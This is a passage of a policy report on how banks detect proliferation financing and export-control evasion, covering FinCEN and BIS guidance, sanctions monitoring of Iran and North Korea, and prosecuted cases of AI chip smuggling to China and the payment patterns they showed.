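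FinCEN also left out every transaction below $500,000. That threshold suits a study of how Iran moves its oil money, but it would exclude most individual purchases in known procurement cases. Li Fangwei's alleged dollar transactions averaged about a tenth of the threshold, and the two payments in the Qiao case were far smaller still. A study of large transfers can therefore identify the companies that fund a procurement network but miss the payments for parts.

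Only 166 companies linked to Iran accounted for 95 percent of the $9 billion in activity. That is few enough for an investigator to work through, and a bank report on one company might lead to several others. In a number of FinCEN's examples, however, the US government sanctioned a company only after the payments. One Hong Kong oil company sent nearly $300 million to a likely shell company in 2024, before it was on any US list that a bank could check.

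The totals also do not suggest that American pressure has had a large effect so far. The 2024 figure covers 12 months and averages $750 million a month. The newer total is larger, but it covers 20 months and averages about $735 million a month, so its size alone is not evidence of progress. FinCEN also found that the networks' methods had stayed relatively consistent through 2026. However, the two totals may not be strictly comparable, and better reporting could have masked a fall in Iranian activity.

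FinCEN's advice to banks also focuses on how money moves. In an alert of 11 May 2026, FinCEN (2026) asked banks to look for the front companies and middlemen who fund purchases for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some Iranian banks set up *rahbar* companies to manage their clients' foreign transactions. These companies use exchange houses to create front companies abroad, which open the bank accounts. According to the alert, a US correspondent bank may notice this activity indirectly, for example when a new company handles unusually large sums or when two companies in unrelated businesses pay each other.

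A good analyst could use these signs without knowing anything about missile parts. They are much more likely to reveal an exchange house that moves millions of dollars a day than a workshop supplier that receives one small payment. Finding the exchange house may be more valuable, since many buyers might depend on it, but it doesn't show that a bank can recognise a forbidden purchase.

The US government has also been meeting the largest banks. Newsroom America reported that FinCEN brought together global financial institutions on 16 September 2026 to discuss cutting off Iran's revenue and procurement networks. According to FinCEN's *Press Releases*, the purpose was to give the banks the information they need. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had told Congress about a similar session in April with law enforcement agencies and 16 of the world's most important banks. Such meetings let officials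 share leads that they cannot put in a public alert, and those leads are probably what banks need most. FinCEN has not announced any case or seizure resulting from the September meeting.

Regulators can also put pressure on the foreign bank that deals directly with the front companies. In August 2026 FinCEN proposed to bar the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank, from US correspondent accounts (Orrick, *Treasury takes coordinated actions targeting Iranian access to UAE banking channels*, 2026). The Treasury estimated that the branches handled about $1.8 billion for more than 100 companies with suspected Iranian links between January 2024 and June 2026 (Willkie, *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE*, 2026), so the business had gone on for at least two and a half years before the proposal. The rule would disrupt those companies more than one blocked payment, because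 they would need another bank with access to dollars, but it would also hurt the branches' lawful customers.

### Who supplies the names

Banks search best when they have a name, so their results depend on the people who find and publish names. For North Korea, a UN panel of experts created by the Security Council in 2009 did much of this work for nearly fifteen years. By the end, it had eight members with backgrounds in fields such as finance, shipping and nuclear technology. They questioned governments and companies, inspected seized goods, and proposed new entries for the sanctions list. Their reports often had long annexes of invoices, company records and payment details. A bank could check its customers against these even when the Security Council had not listed the companies involved.

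On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions and the committee that keeps the list remain, but Russia can also block new names on the list. The list had hardly grown since 2018, even while the panel was still sending the committee evidence.

Eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. They include the United States, South Korea, Japan and several European countries. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and its remote technology workers.

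The new team can use intelligence from its member governments, and Russia cannot veto its findings. It may be as useful as the old panel to a bank in one of the eleven countries. But it has no Security Council mandate, so governments in Africa or Southeast Asia have less reason to answer its questions, and China can dismiss its reports as the work of rival governments. This matters because many of the front companies are in China and Hong Kong.

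The team cannot add anyone to the UN list either. If it names an unlisted company in a report, banks do not automatically have to freeze that company's accounts. The report could still contain evidence that the company acts for a listed party, and the existing freeze would then apply. A cautious bank might investigate on that basis, but a bank that only loads the official list into its software would miss the connection. An FATF assessor who checks how quickly a country applies UN listings might not notice the difference between the two banks.

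National sanctions lists fill part of the gap. On 29 September 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and companies in China, Hong Kong, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye for obtaining weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry, according to Newsroom America. Banks that depend on dollars generally check the US list too, whatever their own law requires. They therefore rely heavily on one government's intelligence and priorities.

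### The case for sanctions that banks rarely enforce in time

Supporters of financial sanctions can accept most of this record and still argue that the rules are worth having. A buyer who expects questions from a bank has to pay for front companies, forged documents and middlemen, and some suppliers and banks will refuse the business altogether. When a network is discovered, the payments give prosecutors evidence and sometimes money to seize. On this view, counting the networks that banks discover misses much of the benefit, because it leaves out these effects and the buyers who were deterred from trying.

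There is good evidence that sanctions can frighten banks. In September 2005 FinCEN named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean business. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks in other countries dropped North Korean customers for fear of the same treatment. North Korea still carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, and it got the money back in 2007 as part of negotiations over its weapons programme.

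US banks also have reason to fear penalties. In autumn 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America for failing to mitigate and report national security risks. Such penalties encourage banks to file more reports, but a bank that wants to protect itself may report any doubtful transaction, which does not necessarily help investigators find a weapons buyer.

The evidence on buyers is less favourable. For *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016), John Park and Jim Walsh interviewed former managers of North Korean state trading companies. They found that sanctions raised the cost of doing business because Chinese middlemen wanted larger commissions for the added risk. But the larger commissions attracted more capable middlemen, which made North Korea better at procurement. The interviews describe conditions before the much tougher UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, and former managers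 may not know about the deals that fell through. Still, the interviews are some of the most direct evidence available on how a procurement network responds to sanctions, and they show that higher costs do not always reduce purchases.

A bank's questions can also lead a customer to disclose less. From 2010, Chinpo left the names of ships off its payment forms because including them had led to questions from a bank in the United States. To the bank, a customer who has learned to omit such details looks much the same as one who has given up after being questioned.

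Help with prosecutions is the easiest benefit to document. Li Fangwei's use of dollars allowed the United States to seize nearly $7 million, although Li remained at large. Dollar payments also let American prosecutors charge Ma's company over sales between China and North Korea. Seizures and prosecutions punish a network and may help expose its partners, but they usually come after years of successful buying. For example, more than 1,000 pressure transducers had reached Iran by the time Sihai Cheng went to prison.

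Payment records do not guarantee a conviction for proliferation financing either. Singapore's prosecutors knew that Chinpo had paid for the *Chong Chon Gang*'s passage, how much it had paid and through which bank. In 2017 the High Court upheld Chinpo's conviction for running an unlicensed remittance business but overturned its conviction under the North Korea regulations, because the prosecution had not shown that the payment could have contributed to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

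## What must banks already do about purchases of controlled technology?

US banks must report payments they suspect are part of export-control evasion, and they may not finance a sale once they know it breaks those controls. Both duties depend on what the goods are and where they are going, so they can apply even when nobody in the deal is on a sanctions list. They therefore cover more than the FATF's definition of proliferation-financing risk, which covers only certain UN asset freezes. But no rule requires banks to find out what each payment is for, and most of the checks the US government recommends begin with a name or an address.

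### Three notices to banks

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on dual-use goods. BIS and FinCEN began issuing joint notices to banks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

In the first, on 28 June 2022, the agencies asked banks to look for attempts to get controlled goods to Russia and Belarus. It created no new legal requirements, as Clifford Chance's *Don't Hit Snooze on This Wake Up Call* (2022) pointed out to the law firm's clients. The agencies also asked banks to add the product's industry code, if they knew it, to any report on the subject, and to include the search term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS", which lets investigators pull up all of these reports at once. According to Steptoe's *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions*, a transaction can be worth reporting even if it breaks no export rule.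 This helps because bank staff usually can't tell whether an export needed a licence.

A second alert, on 19 May 2023, described the controls the US had added since the first alert and kept the same search term. FinCEN also warned that Russia had told its intelligence services to find new ways to import military equipment, according to Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion*.

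The third notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), came out on 6 November and covers the rest of the world. It introduced a second search term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", and focuses on advanced technology that could help a foreign military or a mass surveillance programme. AI chips are in the first category on its list of technologies to scrutinise, and graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip, are in the second. The list also includes quantum and hypersonic technology.

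FinCEN and BIS told banks to review "available commodity descriptions" for these products. The word "available" limits the request considerably, because ordinary transfers often come without a description and the agencies did not tell banks to obtain one.

### Two legal duties

The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, which applied before any of these notices. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone is using it to facilitate a crime, and FinCEN and BIS make clear that this includes export control evasion. The bank must keep its supporting documents for five years and hand them over if investigators ask. FinCEN and BIS ask banks to include the search term but don't require it, so a bank that files a good report without the term has met its legal duty, although BIS may never find the report.

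The other duty is General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports. It forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service an item that falls under the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. The main explanation of how this applies to banks is *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (9 October 2024).

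The prohibition applies to foreign banks as well as American ones, even if no American takes part in the deal. The regulations cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and many foreign goods that contain American parts or were made with American technology. The prohibition also covers violations that have already happened. If someone has smuggled AI servers into China, a bank that knows this and lends against them could be liable, even if it had nothing to do with the shipment.

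The knowledge requirement makes General Prohibition 10 narrower. Under US sanctions, a bank can face a civil penalty for paying a listed company by mistake, but an honest mistake does not violate the prohibition. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has happened or will happen, and the authorities can infer that awareness if the bank consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

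Suppose a trading company in Singapore asks its bank to finance $3 million of AI servers from the United States. The papers name a local data centre as the user, and nothing looks wrong. If the servers end up in China, the bank has probably not broken the prohibition. Now suppose the bank notices a month later that the trading company shares an office with a firm under US export restrictions, and the trading company refuses to explain. If the bank then finances a second order, it may well have "knowledge", even though nobody has proved that either shipment went to China.

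After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may also give it knowledge of a violation by sending information that establishes one. This is one of the few arrangements in which a bank can get a response to its report. Once it has sent this information, BIS expects the bank to stop financing illegal exports for that customer and, if appropriate, to close the account.

US persons, including banks, also may not knowingly finance or otherwise support certain weapons or military-intelligence programmes. This rule can apply even if the goods fall outside the regulations. In May 2025 BIS said that it could cover services that help train AI models for companies based in China or certain other countries, when the provider knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US bank that knowingly financed rented compute for this purpose could therefore be liable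 even if no chip crossed a border.

The maximum penalties are large. Blank Rome's *Export Controls Are a New National Security Focus*, a March 2024 overview for banks, puts the maximum civil penalty at the greater of about $365,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For a $10 million order of chips, the maximum would be $20 million. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

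In practice, banks may face less risk of enforcement. Tyler Grove, a trade lawyer at Akin Gump, told Global Trade Review that enforcement against a bank was probably unlikely without "egregious misconduct". US regulators have since proposed to focus their supervision of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If they adopt those rules, a bank will run more risk by ignoring export controls altogether than by missing one smuggled shipment.

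In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that support Russia's military industry or handle payments for certain goods supplied to Russia, including machine tools, materials for making semiconductors and electronic test equipment. According to Blank Rome, the Treasury can cut such a bank off from its US correspondent accounts or freeze its assets. A control on AI chip purchases would need a similar financial penalty tied to a list of products, but this one applies only to supplies for Russia.

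### What BIS recommends

The rest of the October 2024 guidance is recommended practice. Skipping one of these checks is not in itself illegal, but it may make it harder for a bank to argue later that it didn't know about a violation.

When a bank takes on a customer, BIS recommends that it check the customer against the US export control lists, and repeat the check regularly. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive specified goods. Unlike a sanctions listing, a place on the Entity List does not stop a bank from serving the company, but BIS wants banks to treat it as a strong sign of risk. BIS also wants banks to find out whether the customer trades in goods under US export controls. If so, the bank is expected to ask the customer to certify that it has suitable export controls of its own.

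BIS also suggests that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. The Trade Integrity Project, run by a British research centre, compiles one such list from public trade data and provides it for free. Banks can screen for the names on the list even if they know little about the goods, because the project has already examined the trade records. The guidance doesn't mention a comparable list for AI chips.

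The second set of checks takes place after payment. BIS accepts that banks usually lack the information to judge each transaction before it goes through, so it doesn't expect them to look for most red flags in real time. It recommends that banks review past transactions and refuse further business with the parties if they find a serious red flag they cannot resolve.

BIS singles out four red flags as showing a high probability of evasion: a customer who refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or the company's ownership; a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list; an address shared with a listed party or known for diversion; and a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern. A bank that sees one of these and goes ahead risks having "knowledge", so recommended practice for these four is close to a legal duty.

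A customer can clear up a red flag by showing that the export has a licence or does not need one. BIS won't confirm to a bank that a licence exists, so the bank has to get a copy from the customer. The bank can then use the application number to check the application's status online, which should expose a crude forgery. But this check would not have caught the MKS transducers, which were exported under genuine licences that named false users.

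Reviewing payments after they are made works best against repeat buyers. A network that places one large order through a new company and then closes the company will have the goods before the bank reviews the payment. The bank can still refuse the next payment if it recognises the same owner, address or supplier.

BIS recommends real-time checks only for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports, and only against selected lists. The lists include parties that BIS has barred from exporting, named military-intelligence agencies, and some of the companies on the Entity List, including a group of Chinese supercomputing and AI companies. The bank should screen the names and addresses of every party it learns of in the ordinary course of business, such as the payer and recipient named in the payment message. If it finds a match, it should hold the payment until it establishes that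 the export is legal.

BIS does not expect banks to ask for extra names just to run this check, but banks may not deliberately avoid learning them. It is not entirely clear when a lack of curiosity becomes deliberate avoidance. For a correspondent bank that handles thousands of payments an hour, the practical approach is probably to screen the names in the message and ask questions only when one matches. So the only check that can stop a first payment relies on a list of names.

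### Red flags and the data they need

Several red flags in the November 2023 notice would fit a purchase of AI chips, but some require a bank to know much more than others.

| Red flag from FinCEN and BIS | What the bank needs to know | Where it could find it |
|---|---|---|
| "little to no web presence" | The company's name | An internet search |
| "physically co-located" with a company on the Entity List | Both street addresses | Account records, payment message, Entity List |
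| "last-minute change in payment routing" | The original payment arrangements | Contract or earlier instructions from the customer |
| "does not fit the purchaser's line of business" | What the goods are and what the buyer does | Invoice and customer records, possibly at another bank |
| "significantly overpaying for an item" | The exact model, the quantity and the market price | Detailed invoice and a price survey |

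The first two need no knowledge of chips. A bank can automate the address check, which might have exposed some of Li Fangwei's front companies. The web presence check is weaker, since a website costs little and many honest small traders don't have one.

The last two would reveal more about a chip purchase, but few banks could apply them. A property company that buys $5 million of AI servers is an odd customer, and its own bank would notice if the invoice listed servers. If the payment message gave only an invoice number, the bank would see only a large payment to an electronics supplier. The price test is even harder to apply, because a bank would have to know which processor was in each server and what it cost that month. An honest buyer might also pay extra for quick delivery when chips are scarce.

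FinCEN and BIS warn that no single red flag necessarily shows illegal activity, and they advise banks to weigh all the circumstances. But in the later guidance, BIS says that any one of four red flags may be enough to establish knowledge. A cautious bank will probably stop if it sees one of those four and look further if it sees any of the others.

### Guidance on AI chips, but not for banks

In May 2025 BIS published red flags specific to AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance is for exporters and other companies in the chip trade, and it mentions financial institutions only as an example of an unlikely place to deliver a large number of chips.

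The BIS guidance contains 11 red flags and a list of checks, some of which would suit a bank well. For example, BIS suggests asking whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the main chip controls began, and whether the customer or its parent is headquartered in China. A bank normally collects the date of incorporation and the ownership when it opens an account. It also knows if the customer's only address is a home.

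Other warning signs depend on information that a bank rarely has. A seller should be suspicious if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the servers it has ordered. BIS gives special attention to data centres of 10 megawatts or more, and recommends site visits or independent auditors. A bank might have the engineering plans if it lent money to build the data centre, but not if it only handles the data centre's payments. BIS also tells sellers to be suspicious if a company that rents out compute will not confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China. The company's bank can see who pays the rental bills, but the payer is not always the user of the chips.

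Law firms have begun to adapt these signs for banks. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) recommends looking for payments from companies not listed on the shipping documents as users or recipients, and for new companies that start making large international payments soon after a change in the export rules. A bank can detect the second sign from payment and account records alone, but for the first it needs the shipping documents, or at least the name of the declared user.

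FinCEN appears not to have issued a notice specifically about AI chips. Its public list, *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, had none as of September 2025, and there is no sign of one since. FinCEN issues some advisories to banks privately, so the list may be incomplete. A bank that suspects an illegal chip purchase still has the general duty to report it and can use the worldwide search term.

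Certain advanced Chinese AI chips are easier for banks to judge. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned that these chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, were likely the product of export control violations. Anyone who uses them therefore risks violating General Prohibition 10, which also covers financing. If an invoice lists "Huawei Ascend", the bank has good reason not to proceed, wherever the chips are going.

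A bank can learn much less from the name of an American chip, because most sales are legal and the rules keep changing. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS began in January 2026 to consider licences to export some older chips to China case by case. In November it announced new controls on chips that reach China through third countries (Gonzalez, 2026, *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*). A Chinese payment for AI chips could be legal or illegal depending on details that never appear in the payment message.

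### What 333 reports contained

The best public evidence on results comes from the Russian alerts. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023, analyses 333 reports that used the Russian search term. Financial institutions, almost all of them US banks, filed these between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million each.

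Most of the companies that FinCEN linked to possible evasion were in the electronics industry and made or sold products such as microelectronic components, imaging technology and electronic filters. Others dealt in industrial machinery, including gas compressors, welding equipment and tungsten rods. Of the 1,795 people and companies that the banks named as subjects, 976 had addresses in the United States, 322 in Russia, 130 in China, 126 in Hong Kong, 49 in Turkey and 43 in the UAE. The US total is high partly because many subjects were exporters with accounts at US banks.

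In most cases the transaction details did not specify the exact item. The banks worked out a company's industry from their customer records, invoices and internet research, and inferred what was being bought. In one example, an American maker of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia from December 2021 to October 2022. Payments then came from a company in Central Asia instead. A bank could notice this change without knowing anything about the parts, because it had a record of the exporter's earlier customers. It would have no such record for a front company set up last month to buy chips.

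The reports were evidently of some use to investigators. According to FinCEN, they led BIS to open new investigations and strengthened existing ones, which resulted in detentions and seizures of goods. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the agency had also used some of them to add companies to the Entity List (Export Compliance Daily, *US Shares Export Control Evasion Trends Identified by Banks, Investigating Leads*). This is better evidence than the weapons procurement cases, because here the agency that received the reports credits them with starting investigations. Neither agency gave the number of investigations, seizures or listings.

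The $1 billion is a poor measure of illegal trade. It includes transactions that never went through, as well as follow-up reports and corrections to earlier ones, which may count some of the money more than once. Some of the transactions date back to April 2016, almost six years before the full-scale invasion, and much of this trade was legal then. The banks were reporting suspicions, and FinCEN does not say how many proved correct.

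The total also doesn't show how much the banks missed. Anthony Rapa, a trade lawyer at Blank Rome, told Global Trade Review that the total seemed high for illegal diversion but represented only what banks had detected. It leaves out any report that lacked the search term, and there is no estimate of all illegal sales to Russia to compare it with. Banks also filed these reports when bank compliance departments were thinking about Russia. They might do worse at spotting purchases of a product that most of their staff have never heard of.

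FinCEN does not appear to have published a similar analysis of the worldwide search term. In FinCEN's announcement of the term, Axelrod predicted that it would enable "even more" investigations and listings. Three years later, the public cannot tell how many reports have used it or whether any concerned AI chips.

### Europe's narrower rules

European banks have comparable duties over Russia. EU sanctions forbid EU banks from financing the sale of dual-use goods to Russia, and since October 2024 UK banks have had to report suspected breaches of certain trade sanctions to a new government office. For other destinations, the EU relies on its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which requires licences for exports and some brokering but excludes financial services from its definition of brokering.

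A German bank that finances AI chips for a smuggler who takes them to China may therefore break no EU rule on financing, unless some other law applies. If it knew about the smuggling, it could still break General Prohibition 10, because that American rule applies to the chips wherever they go. How much the bank heeds the rule will depend largely on how much it needs access to dollars.

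## How have restricted AI chips and compute been obtained, and what did the payments show?

In the cases US prosecutors have brought, smugglers bought AI chips through companies that claimed the chips were for users in the United States or Southeast Asia. They paid by ordinary bank transfer. The money often came from a party with no obvious role in the declared sale, such as a shipping company, and the middleman's own bank could have noticed this. No bank has been publicly credited with starting any of these cases. Other Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres instead of smuggling them, and much of this renting was probably legal until November 2026.

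### What the United States restricts

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May.

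The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows licences for some less powerful chips to be considered case by case. It requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list any remote users from China and seven other countries. The licensing office therefore learns who will use the chips, which no payment message would show.

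The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They don't need one for users headquartered in the United States if they report the transaction. BIS chose the five countries because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

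In one Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left, because shipments to either country didn't need a licence at the time. A bank that asked for a licence would have learned only that none was required. A legal shipment to Malaysia now needs either a licence or a user headquartered in the United States, so a bank can ask for evidence of one or the other.

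Front companies could obviously exploit the exception. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The 2023 rule applies if such a company discloses its Chinese parent, but if it hides the parent, an exporter or bank has few records to check because American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN.

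The November rule also covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

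### How many chips reach China illegally

The best-known estimate is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By this estimate, smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

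Grunewald and Fist used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases and accounts for uncertainty in press reports. Six news outlets had independently described large-scale smuggling, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several sellers could have advertised the same chips, or chips they only hoped to get.

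Their paper is somewhat inconsistent about the lower end of the estimate. In the summary they allow for as few as 10,000 chips, but in the main text they argue that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000. In 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The new median is about eleven times that figure, and such a large revision within two years is a reason to treat it with some caution too.

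If the main allegations in later prosecutions are true, 10,000 chips looks too low a figure for all smuggling in 2024. In the largest case, prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. In another, the defendant allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, containing around 71,000 chips if each held eight. The true number is probably lower, because some of the servers held newer and more expensive chips, and prosecutors have not said that every server reached China.

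At the prices in these cases, 140,000 chips would have cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, and most of that money presumably passed through banks. According to the press reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed, smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. A bank looking for customers who overpaid would therefore have missed many of these purchases, even if it had known the market price.

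### A dormant company in Texas

The best-established case is part of Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation into chip smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, had been dormant since 2014 but began buying AI hardware in October 2024. According to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025), the company agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 of the newer H200s for $160,815,000, or about $23,000 per chip. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in October 2025.

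The buyers certified that the chips would stay in the United States, so the sellers had no reason to seek an export licence. Hsu and others then falsified the shipping papers, describing the chips as items such as "adapters". Some of the chips went to China through Singapore or Malaysia. In related charges, prosecutors allege that a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

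Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* traces the funds back to China. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, quotes the US attorney as saying that the company had "virtually no assets or resources" and that some of the money came from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

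Hao Global's bank could have spotted this without knowing what an H100 was. A company with no recent business took in tens of millions of dollars from several Asian countries within months, which is a standard red flag. The bank may have filed a report, but US law would keep it secret. The suppliers' banks had much less to notice, because they would probably have seen only a Texas company paying another American company for computer equipment.

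According to the end-user certificate, the chips were for use in the United States, but Hao Global's bank statements showed that companies in Asia were paying for them. This was the main contradiction, and only somebody with both documents could have seen it. The suppliers had the certificate and Hao Global's bank had the statements.

The authorities broke up the scheme after about $50 million worth of chips had reached China, and stopped another $100 million or so from leaving. The Justice Department has not disclosed what first led investigators to Hsu.

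### Shipping companies that paid for servers

A second case involves a business that did sell computers. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer in California. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the indictment accuses Lui of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. No court has tested the charges.

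Prosecutors allege that EarthMade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted users in those countries. Citing the indictment, Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, an average of more than $17 million a month.

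Large orders for servers fit EarthMade's line of business, so its outgoing payments would have looked normal. The incoming payments were odder, because a shipping company normally has little use for hundreds of AI servers. It might have paid on behalf of a customer, which is lawful, but EarthMade's bank could have asked who the customer was and compared the answer with the user on the shipping documents. The payers' names and an internet search would have been enough to show the bank that it should ask.

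EarthMade could have given its bank the same false documents it allegedly gave others. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers, worth $7.6 million, had gone to a buyer in China. The official evidently got closer to the truth by asking where the goods were, but the public accounts do not show whether that conversation started the case.

Two smaller prosecutions described by Morrison Foerster also involve payments that did not match the declared sale. ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly shipped chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received about $1 million from a company in China that did not appear on the shipping papers. The founders set up ALX 20 days after BIS introduced the relevant licence requirement. ALX also failed a BIS check in Singapore, which is one of the few public clues to how investigators caught a smuggler.

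The other company, Janford Realtor, was supposedly a Florida property business. Prosecutors say it bought AI chips for China, using fake contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand, and that the conspiracy received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Janford never completed a property deal. Money from China could look normal at a property business, since foreigners buy houses in Florida, but it would be much harder to explain if the money then went to a computer supplier.

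A sale can go through even when the purchase doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A drug company might buy a few AI servers for research, but it is unlikely to buy more than a thousand.

### A $2.5 billion customer

The largest prosecution shows that monitoring purchases is much harder when the middleman looks like a big, established customer. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three men connected with an American server manufacturer of supplying buyers in China through a Southeast Asian firm they call "Company-1", according to the Justice Department's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The manufacturer, Super Micro, is not a defendant and says the men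 deceived it.

The men are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so the charges against them remain allegations.

Prosecutors say Company-1 ordered the servers as if for its own use. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

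The money passed through financial institutions in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. To a correspondent bank there, the payments would probably have looked like a foreign technology company paying a regular supplier. Both companies existed, and if the payer matched the declared buyer, the payments would not have raised the red flag that stands out in the EarthMade and ALX cases.

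Company-1's own bank was better placed to notice something wrong. The source of Company-1's $2.5 billion does not appear in the public accounts, but if brokers or Chinese customers sent the money just before each order, the bank could have seen the pattern. It might also have noticed missing payments for rent and electricity. The defendants allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. Running 8,900 servers would take roughly 90 megawatts of power, costing tens of millions of dollars a year. A company that spends billions on servers but almost nothing on rent and electricity is probably not using them. The bank could see this only if Company-1 paid its ordinary bills through the same account, and someone at the bank would have to look for it.

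The clearest early suspicion in the public record came from Super Micro's compliance staff, who placed holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When the auditors came to count the servers in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Physical inspections can also be fooled, although fooling these inspectors required thousands of fake servers and a rented warehouse.

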